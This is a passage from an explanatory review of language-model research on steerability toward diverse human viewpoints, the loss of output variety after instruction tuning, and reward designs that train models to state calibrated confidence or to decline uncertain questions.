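A model that knows only a respondent's age, sex and country cannot tell that person apart from anyone else who fits the description. A few of the person's earlier answers would help more. A fisherman who opposed a lighthouse fee and a market levy will probably oppose the harbour tax too, whatever his neighbours think. To use such evidence, a model has to revise its predictions as it reads the prompt. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) found in *Spectrum Tuning* that ordinary instruction tuning often weakens this ability, and tried to restore it by training models on many sources of human disagreement.

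### Two uses of examples in a prompt

If a prompt shows a base model three English sentences with their French translations, the model will usually translate a fourth. The model could already translate, and the examples only indicate which task to do. Sorensen and colleagues call this capability elicitation.

They distinguish it from in-context steerability, the ability to use information in the prompt to predict a source that the model would otherwise treat as unlikely. For example, general knowledge of emails isn't enough for a model to write emails in a particular person's style. The model has to treat many styles as possible at first, then shift toward those that fit samples of the person's writing.

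Suppose half the fishermen in a port support 90% of official proposals and the other half support 10%. Before seeing any of a fisherman's answers, a model should give a 50% chance that he supports the next proposal. If he supported the last one, there is a 90% chance that he belongs to the first half, so the prediction should rise to

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

A second supportive answer should raise it to 0.89. A model that is hard to steer would stay near its first estimate. A highly steerable model might be able to represent a viewpoint missing from its training data if the prompt contained enough of it.

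### Learning from single answers

Sorensen and colleagues turned more than 40 data sources into more than 90 tasks, with about 50,000 training and test sequences in all. Many sequences contain one person's responses, such as survey answers, film ratings, votes in online town halls or judgments about which comments are hateful. Others contain haiku, baby names or the results of simulated coin tosses. Most of the tasks have no single correct output.

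A training sequence usually starts with a description of the source, followed by examples in random order. Each example has an output and, if the task needs one, an input such as a survey question. The model reads the whole sequence, but only the outputs and their end markers count toward the loss, the quantity that training reduces. A fifth of the sequences omit the description, and in those the first output doesn't count because the model would have nothing to base a prediction on.

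Training on the first output after a description rewards the model for covering the whole range of likely answers. Training on later outputs rewards it for learning from the earlier ones, and the shuffling keeps it from relying on their order. The model goes through the data only once, because repeated passes would encourage it to memorize particular answers instead of estimating how often people give them.

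The loss for each answer is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the model gave it. Suppose 70% of people say yes to a question and 30% say no. If the model gives "yes" a probability of $q$, its average loss is

$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

Predicting 70% gives an average loss of 0.61 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), while predicting 99% gives 1.39. Predicting 50% gives only 0.69, so the overconfident model does worse than one that treats the answers as equally likely. Measuring accuracy would not reveal the overconfidence, because models that predict 70% and 99% both choose "yes" and are right 70% of the time.

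The 0.61 nats are unavoidable because people disagree. The overconfident model's other 0.78 nats of loss are the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which SubPOP's training also reduces. Spectrum Tuning can therefore teach a model how people's answers divide even though each training example contains only one person's answer.

### What instruction tuning does to steerability

To measure the effect of ordinary post-training, Sorensen and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tried several prompt layouts for the instruction-tuned versions and kept the best. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7, with no significant change in most of the rest. Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, which is close to what post-training teaches.

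The researchers ran the same comparison on eight ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, again with examples in the prompt. Accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in only 2. So the instruction-tuned models could still use examples of a familiar task, but they had more trouble when the examples should have changed what they expected a person to answer.

The damage varied by model. For Gemma and Qwen, the loss on questions with fixed options was higher after instruction tuning in all 50 comparisons. For Llama, it was higher in 11 of 25 and lower in 3. The developers of these finished models combined many kinds of training, so the comparison can't show which kind caused the damage.

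Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, ran a more controlled experiment. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, one from each end of a cultural dimension, such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six dimensions, they trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 toward one end at a time. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions.

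With more training, the models also became worse at answering from the opposite side when explicitly told to. This happened even with questions about work and family, topics the researchers had kept out of training. Preference training and reinforcement learning had similar effects in the models the researchers tried them on.

When a model couldn't be steered, it usually also failed to recognize which of two answers expressed the requested view. Dierking and colleagues took the Llama models whose steering and recognition scores had fallen to nearly zero and fine-tuned them on recognition questions alone. Both scores rose above 90% on new questions, while the models mostly kept their trained default. The earlier training had evidently not erased the opposing view. But the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so some of the recovery may have come from practice with that wording.

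The experiment shows how one-sided training can make a model harder to steer, but it doesn't measure how much harder ordinary chatbots have become to steer. It also tests how a model responds to explicit instructions, whereas Sorensen and colleagues mostly tested whether a model could infer a viewpoint from examples.

### Results on new data sources

Sorensen and colleagues applied Spectrum Tuning to the three base models, then tested them on data sources they had kept out of training. In one sequence from the World Values Survey, a Serbian respondent has no confidence in the press, is not very happy and worries about civil war. The model must predict whether this person belongs to an environmental organization.

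| Task | Loss, base | Loss, instruction-tuned | Loss, Spectrum-tuned | Loss, equal probabilities | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British policy opinions | 2.57 | 7.45 | 2.14 | 1.95 | 21.6% | 22.7% |
| World Values Survey | 1.60 | 3.40 | 1.42 | Varies | 41.6% | 42.9% |
| Number game | 0.76 | 1.28 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 65.5% | 70.0% |
| Chatbot preferences | 1.62 | 3.70 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 42.0% | 43.0% |
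| Flight choices | 1.35 | 2.80 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 42.3% | 39.0% |

(Figures are averages over the three models. In the number game, people see a few numbers from an unknown set and say whether another number belongs to it. The flight choices come from simulated travelers. The equal-probability column is not an experiment. It gives the loss, in nats, of a model that treats every option as equally likely.)

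The Spectrum-tuned models had a lower loss than their base models in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Their accuracy was about the same in 10 of the 15, higher in 3 and lower in 2. When they predicted free text or numbers, their loss matched the base model's in 28 of 33 comparisons, was lower in 4 and was higher in 1.

On flight choices and chatbot preferences, the Spectrum-tuned models' losses were no lower than those from giving every option equal probability (see the equal-probabilities column), and on British opinions they were higher. The models still chose the right option more often than chance, so they had learned something about each person. But much of the improvement in loss seems to come from the models being less overconfident. The British task also gave them little to learn from, since they saw only one or two of each person's earlier answers.

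Part of the gain doesn't require data about disagreement. When the researchers trained models on 3,900 sequences of ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions in the same format, the average loss on these five tasks was 3% higher than with full Spectrum Tuning. Training on 3,900 sequences from the main dataset gave the same result, while the base models' loss was 19% higher. Most of the difference apparently comes from learning the format, and so giving little probability to invalid answers.

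The Spectrum-tuned version was also the best calibrated of the three in 9 of 15 comparisons. For Gemma on the World Values Survey, expected calibration error was 0.015 in the base model, 0.223 after instruction tuning and 0.006 after Spectrum Tuning. Instruction tuning doesn't always damage calibration, however, as Llama's instruction-tuned version was better calibrated than its base model on four of the five tasks. These figures are based on computed probabilities rather than confidence the models stated.

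The held-out test data came from different sources than the training data, but not necessarily from unfamiliar kinds of people. The training data included thousands of sequences of answers to American opinion surveys, as well as the preferences of chatbot users around the world. British views on taxes and childcare are also common in web text, so the base models' pretraining data probably included plenty about them.

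Matching a base model is a limited success, because base models were never specially trained to predict people. If Spectrum Tuning had taught a general skill of inferring someone's views from a few answers, accuracy should have risen by more than about one point on the two opinion tasks. Larger gains may be possible, since accuracy on the World Values Survey averaged 44.8% in a later run that updated the model more often, about three points above the base models. But the average loss over the five tasks rose by 5%.

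### Variety and population distributions

The clearest benefit appeared when models had no examples to follow. Sorensen and colleagues gave them 22 short tasks, such as naming a car brand or a prime number, and counted the different valid answers in 100 attempts. Given only a task description, the Spectrum-tuned Gemma, Qwen and Llama models averaged 40.5, 32.2 and 37.4 different valid answers. The better of each model's other two versions averaged 6.2, 10.1 and 24.0.

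Instruction-tuned models usually gave valid answers but repeated them, while base models gave varied answers that were mostly invalid. When given three examples as well as a description, the base models nearly caught up with the Spectrum-Tuned models, averaging 44.2 different valid answers to their 49.2.

The results were less consistent when people judged Gemma's answers to open-ended requests. On one set of 100 prompts, Spectrum Tuning produced more answers that were both usable and distinct than either alternative. On another set, it did about as well as the base model, perhaps because many prompts had requirements such as "in five words", which the Spectrum-tuned model often ignored.

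Other work from 2026 also finds that post-training reduces variety. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), base models continued Reddit conversations in more varied ways than versions tuned to follow instructions or to reason. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras followed the Olmo 3 models through each stage of post-training in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). They found that a training method's effect on variety depended on the data, and that having the models write out their reasoning didn't cause the loss. These findings fit the differences between Llama and the other two models in Sorensen and colleagues' comparisons.

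When a model is asked to name a car brand, any brand is a good answer, but to represent a population it must also give each view the right weight. Sorensen and colleagues tested this by giving models a description and a question but no examples. They compared the models' probabilities with the correct ones using Jensen–Shannon divergence, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Task | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
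|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing colored balls from an urn | 0.085 | 0.156 | 0.035 |
| Interest in new books, by group | 0.071 | 0.306 | 0.056 |
| Survey answers, by country | 0.097 | 0.236 | 0.086 |
| British policy opinions | 0.143 | 0.371 | 0.141 |

(Figures are averages over the three models, for four of the seven datasets.)

Across the seven datasets, Spectrum Tuning improved on the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, matched it in 10 and did worse in 1. Instruction tuning did worse than the base model on every dataset. Similarly, it narrowed the simulated survey answers in Ziaei's study. The researchers behind Spectrum Tuning believe it is the first method to beat base models at this on unfamiliar datasets.

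The largest of the four gains was on the urn task, where the prompt gives the number of balls of each color and the model only has to work out the proportions. The match with British opinions barely improved. Spectrum Tuning therefore seems better at helping a model express a distribution it can work out than at teaching it how people's views divide.

The choice of training data did matter here. Training on the 3,900 ordinary questions worsened the average divergence from 0.083 in the base models to 0.111. The same amount of data from the main training set left it at 0.086, and the full set of 38,800 sequences lowered it to 0.069.

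### Predicting particular people

Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, used Spectrum Tuning in a competition to predict how people would rate pieces of text. Annotators for the four datasets had judged whether a message was ironic, how sarcastic a reply was, whether two questions meant the same thing, and whether one statement followed from another. The system combined Spectrum Tuning with further training on each dataset. Its prompts contained a person's demographic details and as many of their earlier ratings as would fit, usually between 16 and 35. The system won overall at predicting both individual ratings and how a group's ratings would divide.

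Spectrum Tuning contributed little to the individual predictions. Without it, the error rate on irony rose from 28.9% to 30.3%, but performance on the other three datasets didn't change significantly. The earlier ratings mattered much more. When Sorensen and Choi left only one of them in the prompt, performance fell significantly on all four datasets. Removing the demographic details made a significant difference only for irony, where the error rate rose to 29.5%.

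This suggests that a few of a person's own judgments can reveal more about them than a demographic label. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) reports a similar result from another project. Grouping people by values inferred from their earlier judgments predicted their ratings far better than sorting them into the same number of demographic groups.

The competition tested systems on new texts, but most of the annotators already had ratings in the training data, including all 506 in the irony test. The results therefore don't show how well the system would predict the ratings of someone from a community absent from that data.

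### Making chat models steerable

Spectrum-tuned models make poor chatbots. On a test of following precise instructions, Spectrum-tuned Gemma scored 41%, about the same as the base model's 44% and far below the instruction-tuned version's 81%. The models also try to imitate whatever source the prompt describes, even a harmful one, because Sorensen and colleagues didn't train them to refuse. The researchers suggest that chatting well and covering a wide range of possible answers may conflict so much that developers need a separate model for each.

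In a more encouraging experiment, they applied Spectrum Tuning to the instruction-tuned models instead of the base models. The average divergence from the correct distributions fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same as when they started from base models, and most of the damage to steerability disappeared too. So instruction tuning doesn't permanently prevent a model from representing disagreement. But they don't report how well these versions still worked as chatbots.

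Dierking and colleagues tried to prevent the loss of variety during reinforcement learning, which can turn a small difference in reward into near-certainty, much as preference training can exaggerate a small majority among survey answers. Their method lets developers specify how often each view should appear, and penalizes the model for departing from that target. If $p(s)$ is the share of answers that would express view $s$ after ordinary training and $q(s)$ is the target share, the new optimum is proportional to

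$$p(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 (ignore the target) to 1 (match it exactly). If ordinary training would leave two views with shares of 99% and 1%, an even target with $\alpha$ at 0.5 would raise the rarer view's share to about 9%. Within each view, the method still prefers the answers that earn the most reward.

One language model decides which prompts call for a range of views, and another rates where each answer falls between two opposing views. The researchers compare the answers to all these prompts, taken together, with the target, so the model being trained doesn't have to vary its answer when a question is repeated.

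The researchers have tried this method with one 8-billion-parameter model in two settings. Training made the model favor the rewarded side of one cultural dimension and brought its answers on another dimension closer to the target. They have not yet tested whether the method keeps a model steerable. The method also requires developers to decide how often each view should appear, so the target would leave out any view they haven't thought of.

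## Rewarding models for stating how sure they are

Spectrum Tuning improved the calibration of the probabilities that models compute, but people who use a chatbot see only its words. A model can give its own answer a low probability and still state it without expressing doubt, much as the Classical Chinese model registered invented events but didn't say that it lacked knowledge of them. Lin, Hilton and Evans began work on this problem in 2022 by fine-tuning GPT-3 to state its confidence, with its measured accuracy as the target. More recent methods mostly use reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on how sure the model says it is or on whether it declines to answer.

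### Why the usual reward favours guessing

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose someone asks a model in which year a port introduced its harbour tax, and the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right. Guessing earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" always earns 0. In general, a guess that is right with probability $p$ earns

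$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

so guessing beats declining unless the guess is certain to be wrong. This may be why, in Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison, this stage of training made a model decline unanswerable questions less often.

The reward also depends only on the answer. "It was 1874" and "It may have been 1874, but I am guessing" earn the same reward, so training gives a model no incentive to keep the warning.

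### Adding a penalty for misplaced confidence

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues had a model write both an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

The first term rewards being right. The second, known as the Brier score, is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. For an answer that is right with probability $p$, the average reward is

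$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The stated confidence appears only in the last bracket, so the model earns most by stating the true probability, $q = p$. Its average reward is then $p^2$. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the possibilities look like this:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
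| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the reward is also highest for the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 at best, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09.

Both terms are necessary. With the penalty alone, the 60% answer would earn −0.24 at best, while an absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn a perfect 0. Damani and colleagues warn that models trained only for calibration could learn to give such answers.

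The penalty also needs a limit. The logarithmic score behind Spectrum Tuning has no lower bound. If it were added to the reward for correctness, the 60% answer would average about −0.07 at best, so the absurd answer would again score higher.

Under the combined reward, a model still has no reason to decline to answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average if the model states 10%, which is slightly more than it would earn by declining. The reward teaches a model to state accurately how likely its guesses are to be right, but someone else must decide which guesses are too uncertain to show.

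### How much calibration carries over

In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked evidence it needed. They then tested it on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. They also trained a model on 15,000 mathematics problems and tested it on five datasets from other subjects.

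| Trained on | Reward | Accuracy, familiar | Calibration error, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Calibration error, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Nothing | None | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | Correctness | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
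| Mathematics | Correctness and confidence | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

(The first three rows use HotpotQA as the familiar material and the last three use mathematics.)

On familiar material, the new reward greatly improved calibration and lowered accuracy by less than one point. The calibration improvement was smaller on unfamiliar datasets, and how much smaller depends on the baseline. For the model trained on HotpotQA, the advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning fell by about a quarter, from 0.34 to 0.25. It stayed that large partly because ordinary reinforcement learning had made calibration on unfamiliar datasets worse. The improvement over the base model fell by more than three fifths, from 0.50 to 0.19. For the model trained on mathematics, the improvement over the base model fell from 0.29 to 0.20.

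An error of 0.21 is still large, but the model's relative confidence seems to have carried over to new subjects more reliably than its overall level of confidence. Its confidence statements separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the unfamiliar datasets. The model trained on correctness alone scored 0.50 on both, no better than chance. For the model trained on mathematics, the AUC fell more, from 0.67 to 0.60.

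A separate classifier trained to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right did nearly as well on HotpotQA, with a calibration error of 0.07. On unfamiliar datasets its error was 0.24, but its AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones was only 0.58. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model learning to answer and to judge its answers at the same time can use what it computes for one task in the other.

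Before stating its confidence, the model writes an analysis of what might be wrong with its answer. This analysis reduces calibration error, but the reward reduces it more. On unfamiliar datasets, the rewarded model's error was 0.21 with the analysis and 0.26 without it. Asking the ordinary model for the same analysis lowered its error only from 0.46 to 0.39.

In one attempt to improve the model's uncertainty analyses, the researchers first fine-tuned it on analyses that DeepSeek-R1 had written for 500 of the base model's solutions, then trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics. This produced the best calibration on unfamiliar datasets (0.18), but accuracy on them was 43.8%, compared with the base model's 47.8%.

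A model's confidence statements can also contradict one another. If it answers a question with 1874 at 70% confidence in one attempt and 1881 at 60% confidence in another, it must be overconfident in at least one of those answers. After training on HotpotQA, the model's confidence in competing answers usually added up to about 100% on that dataset, but to more than 100% on unfamiliar ones.

"Unfamiliar" here means a change of subject and question format. All the questions have one accepted answer, and the subjects are common in web text. The experiment doesn't test whether the model would become appropriately less confident when asked about a community that its pretraining text barely mentions.

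### Learning from disagreement among a model's own answers

A single outcome tells a model little about a probability, since an answer with a 60% chance of being right is marked either 1 or 0. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, gave the model a smoother target. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer each training question several times, represented the answers as vectors, and arranged the similarities between them in a matrix. After normalization, the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of this matrix add up to 1, and the spread of the answers is

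$$H = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

If every answer means the same thing, one eigenvalue is 1 and the entropy $H$ is 0. If half the answers mean one thing and the other half mean something unrelated, two eigenvalues are 0.5 and the entropy is one bit.

Entropy isn't a probability, so the researchers used questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts it into a chance of being wrong, $u^*$. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model reads a question and an answer it gave earlier, then writes its own estimate $u$ of the chance that the answer is wrong. The reward is

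$$R = 1 - \max(0.05,\ \lvert u - u^* \rvert)$$

If the target is 0.4 and the model writes 0.6, its reward is 0.8, whether or not the answer is right. Training used two sets of trivia questions, and the held-out test was GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Reward | Calibration error, trivia | AUC, trivia | Calibration error, mathematics | AUC, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
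| Squared gap from the outcome | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Gap from the entropy target | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

(In all three rows, the model reasons before stating its confidence.)

The model's calibration error on mathematics was only 0.03, but its AUC shows that it was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the model trained on outcomes. The two models differed in their overall level of confidence. A model whose usual confidence happens to match its accuracy on GSM8K would have a low calibration error there, and one dataset can't show whether the match would hold elsewhere. The comparison also doesn't test Damani and colleagues' full method, because the answers were fixed and the models learned only to judge them.

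This target has a more serious weakness for little-known viewpoints. If a model repeats the same stereotype about a community every time, the entropy is 0. Because the curve preserves the order of the entropies, it must give that answer its lowest estimated chance of being wrong. Training on the target would then teach the model to state the stereotype confidently.

### Matching a requested distribution

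Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, use "calibration" in another sense. Their models learned to produce random outputs in the proportions a prompt asks for. Ordinary chat models are bad at this. When Qwen3-14B was asked 100 times to name a random city, animal or food, only about 11% of its answers were distinct.

The training prompts ask for one random number from a named distribution. In one version, the researchers calculate the right probability for each next token. Suppose the numbers from 1 to 12 should be equally likely and the model writes them digit by digit. Four of them (1, 10, 11 and 12) begin with 1, so the first digit should be 1 with a probability of one third. After that 1, there are four options, which are to stop or to write 0, 1 or 2, and each should have a probability of one quarter. The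 other version is ordinary fine-tuning on numbers drawn from the distribution. The two versions worked about equally well.

Baldelli and colleagues trained 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on 24 families of distributions and tested them on 12 others. Some of the held-out families are closely related to the training ones, but one has four separate peaks, while no training family has more than one peak inside its range. Training typically cut the Wasserstein distance between the models' outputs and the requested distribution by half to three quarters.

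The skill also carried over to requests in words. The share of distinct answers rose significantly in 8 of the 12 models, and in Qwen3-14B it reached 49% with the first version of the training. In the other four, it fell or didn't change significantly. Many models became worse at arithmetic, perhaps because they had practised giving short answers without reasoning.

This training could help with simulated survey respondents, since a model can predict disagreement and still give the same answer every time, as GPT-4o did in Ziaei's study. Practice at sampling might make its answers match its prediction more closely, but it wouldn't make the prediction more accurate. And if the proportions are already written down, a random number generator can sample from them exactly and with less computation, as Baldelli and colleagues acknowledge. The training also gives a model no information about whether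 its factual answers are right.

### Rewarding a model for stopping

A user who needs to make a decision may prefer "I don't know" to an answer with a low confidence score. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) directly trained models to choose between answering and declining. The reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and $c$, a value between 0 and 1, for declining. To maximize its average reward, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds $c$.

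In practice, standard reinforcement learning often failed to find this policy. In a test where a small network had to solve a maze or return to a safe square, it soon returned every time when $c$ was 0.3 or more, and almost never returned when $c$ was 0.1. A language model trained on mathematics with $c$ at 0.4 eventually declined every training problem. Once a model almost always declines, it gets very little learning signal from anything else it does, so further training can't easily reverse this.

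The researchers therefore maximized a different quantity. If $p_S$ is the probability of success on a problem and $p_E$ the probability of an error, it is

$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E)$$

The first logarithm falls without limit as success becomes rare, which keeps pushing the model to try. This changes the best policy slightly. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability $s$, less than $c$, and the model can only choose how often to attempt the problem. The quantity is then highest when the model attempts it with probability

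$$\frac{1-c}{1-s}$$

When $c$ is 0.8 and the model has a 10% chance of success, it should try about 22% of the time, whereas under the original reward it should always decline.

Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Each problem ended with a sentence that specified one of five levels of caution, and each level had its own value of $c$, from 0 to 0.8. On problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the larger model's error rate fell from 79.1% at the least cautious level to 8.9% at the most cautious, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

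If the model always answered at the least cautious level, as instructed, these figures imply that at the most cautious level it got about 18% of the problems right, got 9% wrong and declined to answer the rest. About a third of its answers were therefore wrong. Arora and colleagues also trained models with Damani and colleagues' reward and had them decline whenever their stated confidence fell below a threshold. At the same error rate, the models trained to decline solved more problems than the models that used a threshold.

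The researchers also tested outside mathematics with AbstentionBench, which includes questions about history, medicine, geography and morality, some of which a model should decline to answer. The average F1 score for declining at the right time rose from 0.47 with a little caution to 0.68 with the most caution. An instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 0.59. This is encouraging, but a model can get a high F1 score by declining too often. If half the questions on a test should be declined, a model that declined all of them would score 0.67.

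Rewarding caution can increase success. In the game Minesweeper, where one wrong move ends the game, a 4-billion-parameter model trained only to win cleared 67.4% of boards and hit a mine on 17.0%. When training also included a reward of 0.5 for surviving without clearing the board, the model cleared 77.4% and hit a mine on 6.0%. Arora and colleagues think learning to survive leads the model to positions from which it can win more easily.

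Before declining a math problem, the trained model often writes that it doesn't remember the right technique or has run out of time. The reward depends only on the outcome, not on whether these explanations are true, so they are weak evidence of why the model declined.

### How often commercial models guess

The experiments on confidence and declining used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. For the large models that people use, the best available evidence is how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge with questions from business, law, health, the sciences and other fields. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, there are 3,000 of them, all requiring an open answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is

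$$h = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions declined}}$$

so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer to a question that it can't answer correctly.

The rate varies widely between models. Artificial Analysis put it at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, November 2026) and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026), both at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11%, and its Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest of any model, at 4%.

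A model could reach 0% by declining everything, so the rate has to be read together with accuracy. The firm's net score rewards right answers, subtracts wrong ones and ignores refusals. If $a$ is the share of right answers, the net score as a fraction is apparently

$$N = a - h(1-a)$$

Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, and Claude Opus 5.5 follows with 48. Solving for $a$ gives about 59% right for Carbon and 65% for Opus. Carbon still scores higher because it gives wrong answers to about 5% of all the questions, compared with about 17% for Opus. Argon isn't among the top three on net score, which implies that it answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

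Guessing has become less common. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* (November 2025) reported that the best of 40 models had a net score of 13 and only four scored above zero. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate of guessing fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. The later figure of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra may not mean that guessing increased, because Artificial Analysis had by then removed questions that had become too easy.

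Artificial Analysis (2025) blames much of the guessing on tests that don't penalize wrong answers, which encourage developers to build models that attempt every question. The usual training reward creates the same incentive for the model itself. The firm's own overall index weights accuracy on these questions at 10% and avoiding wrong answers at 5%.

These figures don't show how well the models state their confidence. The test distinguishes answering from declining, but a user may also need to know whether an answer is nearly certain or only slightly better than a guess.

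### Whether calibrated numbers amount to humility

Suppose a model answers 50 trivia questions with 70% internal confidence in each answer and gets 35 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but if every reply reads "The answer is X", a user who trusts them all will be wrong 30% of the time without warning. *The Polite Liar* uses this example to argue that humility requires both calibration and claiming no more than the evidence supports. A doctor who is 60% sure of a diagnosis but tells the patient "You definitely have it" is irresponsible, even if the doctor's private estimates are accurate over many patients.

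According to the paper, developers make the problem worse when they train models on human preferences, because people tend to prefer fluent, assertive answers. The paper proposes rewarding models for wording that matches their confidence. A model would answer directly when its confidence is above 90%, qualify the answer between 60% and 80%, and begin with its doubts below 60%. The argument is conceptual, with no experiments.

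But developers can train stated confidence directly. Damani and colleagues' model writes its confidence as a number in the reply, where the user can read it, and loses reward on average when the number is wrong. A simple program could also turn the number into a phrase such as "I'm not certain". Arora and colleagues' method trains the model to say "I don't know". So the trivia example is a good objection to measuring hidden probabilities, but it doesn't apply to a model that reports those probabilities accurately.

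Other parts of the objection still hold. The reward depends only on the number and the final answer, so a model could write three assertive paragraphs and put "60%" at the end. A single number can also leave out what a humble answer would include. In another of the paper's examples, a student asks what caused the collapse of Bronze Age societies. A model might give 40% to invasions by the Sea Peoples, 30% to climate change and 20% to the breakdown of economic and political systems. "The Sea Peoples, 40%" would be calibrated, but a better answer would explain that historians disagree and describe the other theories.

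*The Polite Liar* also calls for training that penalizes unjustified confidence even when the answer turns out to be right. Damani and colleagues' reward does this only on average. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, states 100% confidence and happens to be right, it earns a reward of 1.00, but stating 60% would have earned only 0.84. Jenane and colleagues' reward comes closer, because it compares the stated confidence with a target that doesn't depend on whether that answer was right. But their target measures how consistent the model is rather than how much evidence it has.

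The experiments therefore show that training can produce one part of humility, which is stating confidence that roughly matches accuracy on questions like those in training. The match is weaker on other questions. None of the experiments measured whether people who read the statements relied on the model less when it was likely to be wrong.

### Questions without a right answer

Damani and colleagues' reward and the rule for declining both need an answer key. Jenane and colleagues also need one to convert entropy into a chance of being wrong. No answer key can settle whether a harbour tax is fair. A developer could use people's survey answers as the key, but the model would then learn something different.

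Suppose 60% of the fishermen oppose the tax and 40% support it, and each time the question comes up in training, the answer marked correct is that of one fisherman chosen at random. A reward of 1 for matching that answer favours always giving the majority answer, as Ziaei's reward did. The reward for stated confidence does too, because answering "oppose" with a confidence of 60% earns 0.36 on average, while answering "support" with a confidence of 40% earns 0.16. The model would learn to give the majority view every time, with a confidence of 60%.

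A figure of 60% would also mean that 60% of the fishermen agree, whereas on a factual question it would mean the model is 60% sure its answer is true. The figure would change if the researchers asked the merchants instead, and a user could easily mistake it for the chance that the majority is right.

Training can reward a model for how well it predicts the whole distribution of people's answers, instead of a single answer. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, using OpinionQA, a set of opinion-survey questions. Before training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's predictions had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.060 from people's answers, where 0 is a perfect match. Rewarding exact matches with individual answers increased the divergence to 0.182, while scoring the whole predicted distribution reduced it to 0.036.

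But even an accurate distribution may not show why people's answers differ. Li and colleagues give the example of a Van Gogh painting of a river at night. Half the viewers might find it peaceful and the other half sad, or every viewer might be torn between the two feelings. A prediction of 50% for each feeling is calibrated in both cases. In the first case, it would help to know whose view the user wants, while in the second, each viewer may need more information to decide.

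Their own method has the model list the beliefs that people might hold, estimate how common each one is, and predict how its holders would answer. When the training data shows that someone answered "sad", Bayes' rule divides the credit among the beliefs according to how likely each was to produce that answer. If $w_k$ is the estimated share of people with belief $k$ and $u_k(y)$ the predicted probability that they give answer $y$, then, leaving aside demographic information, belief $k$ receives

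$$r_k(y) = \frac{w_k\,u_k(y)}{\sum_j w_j\,u_j(y)}$$

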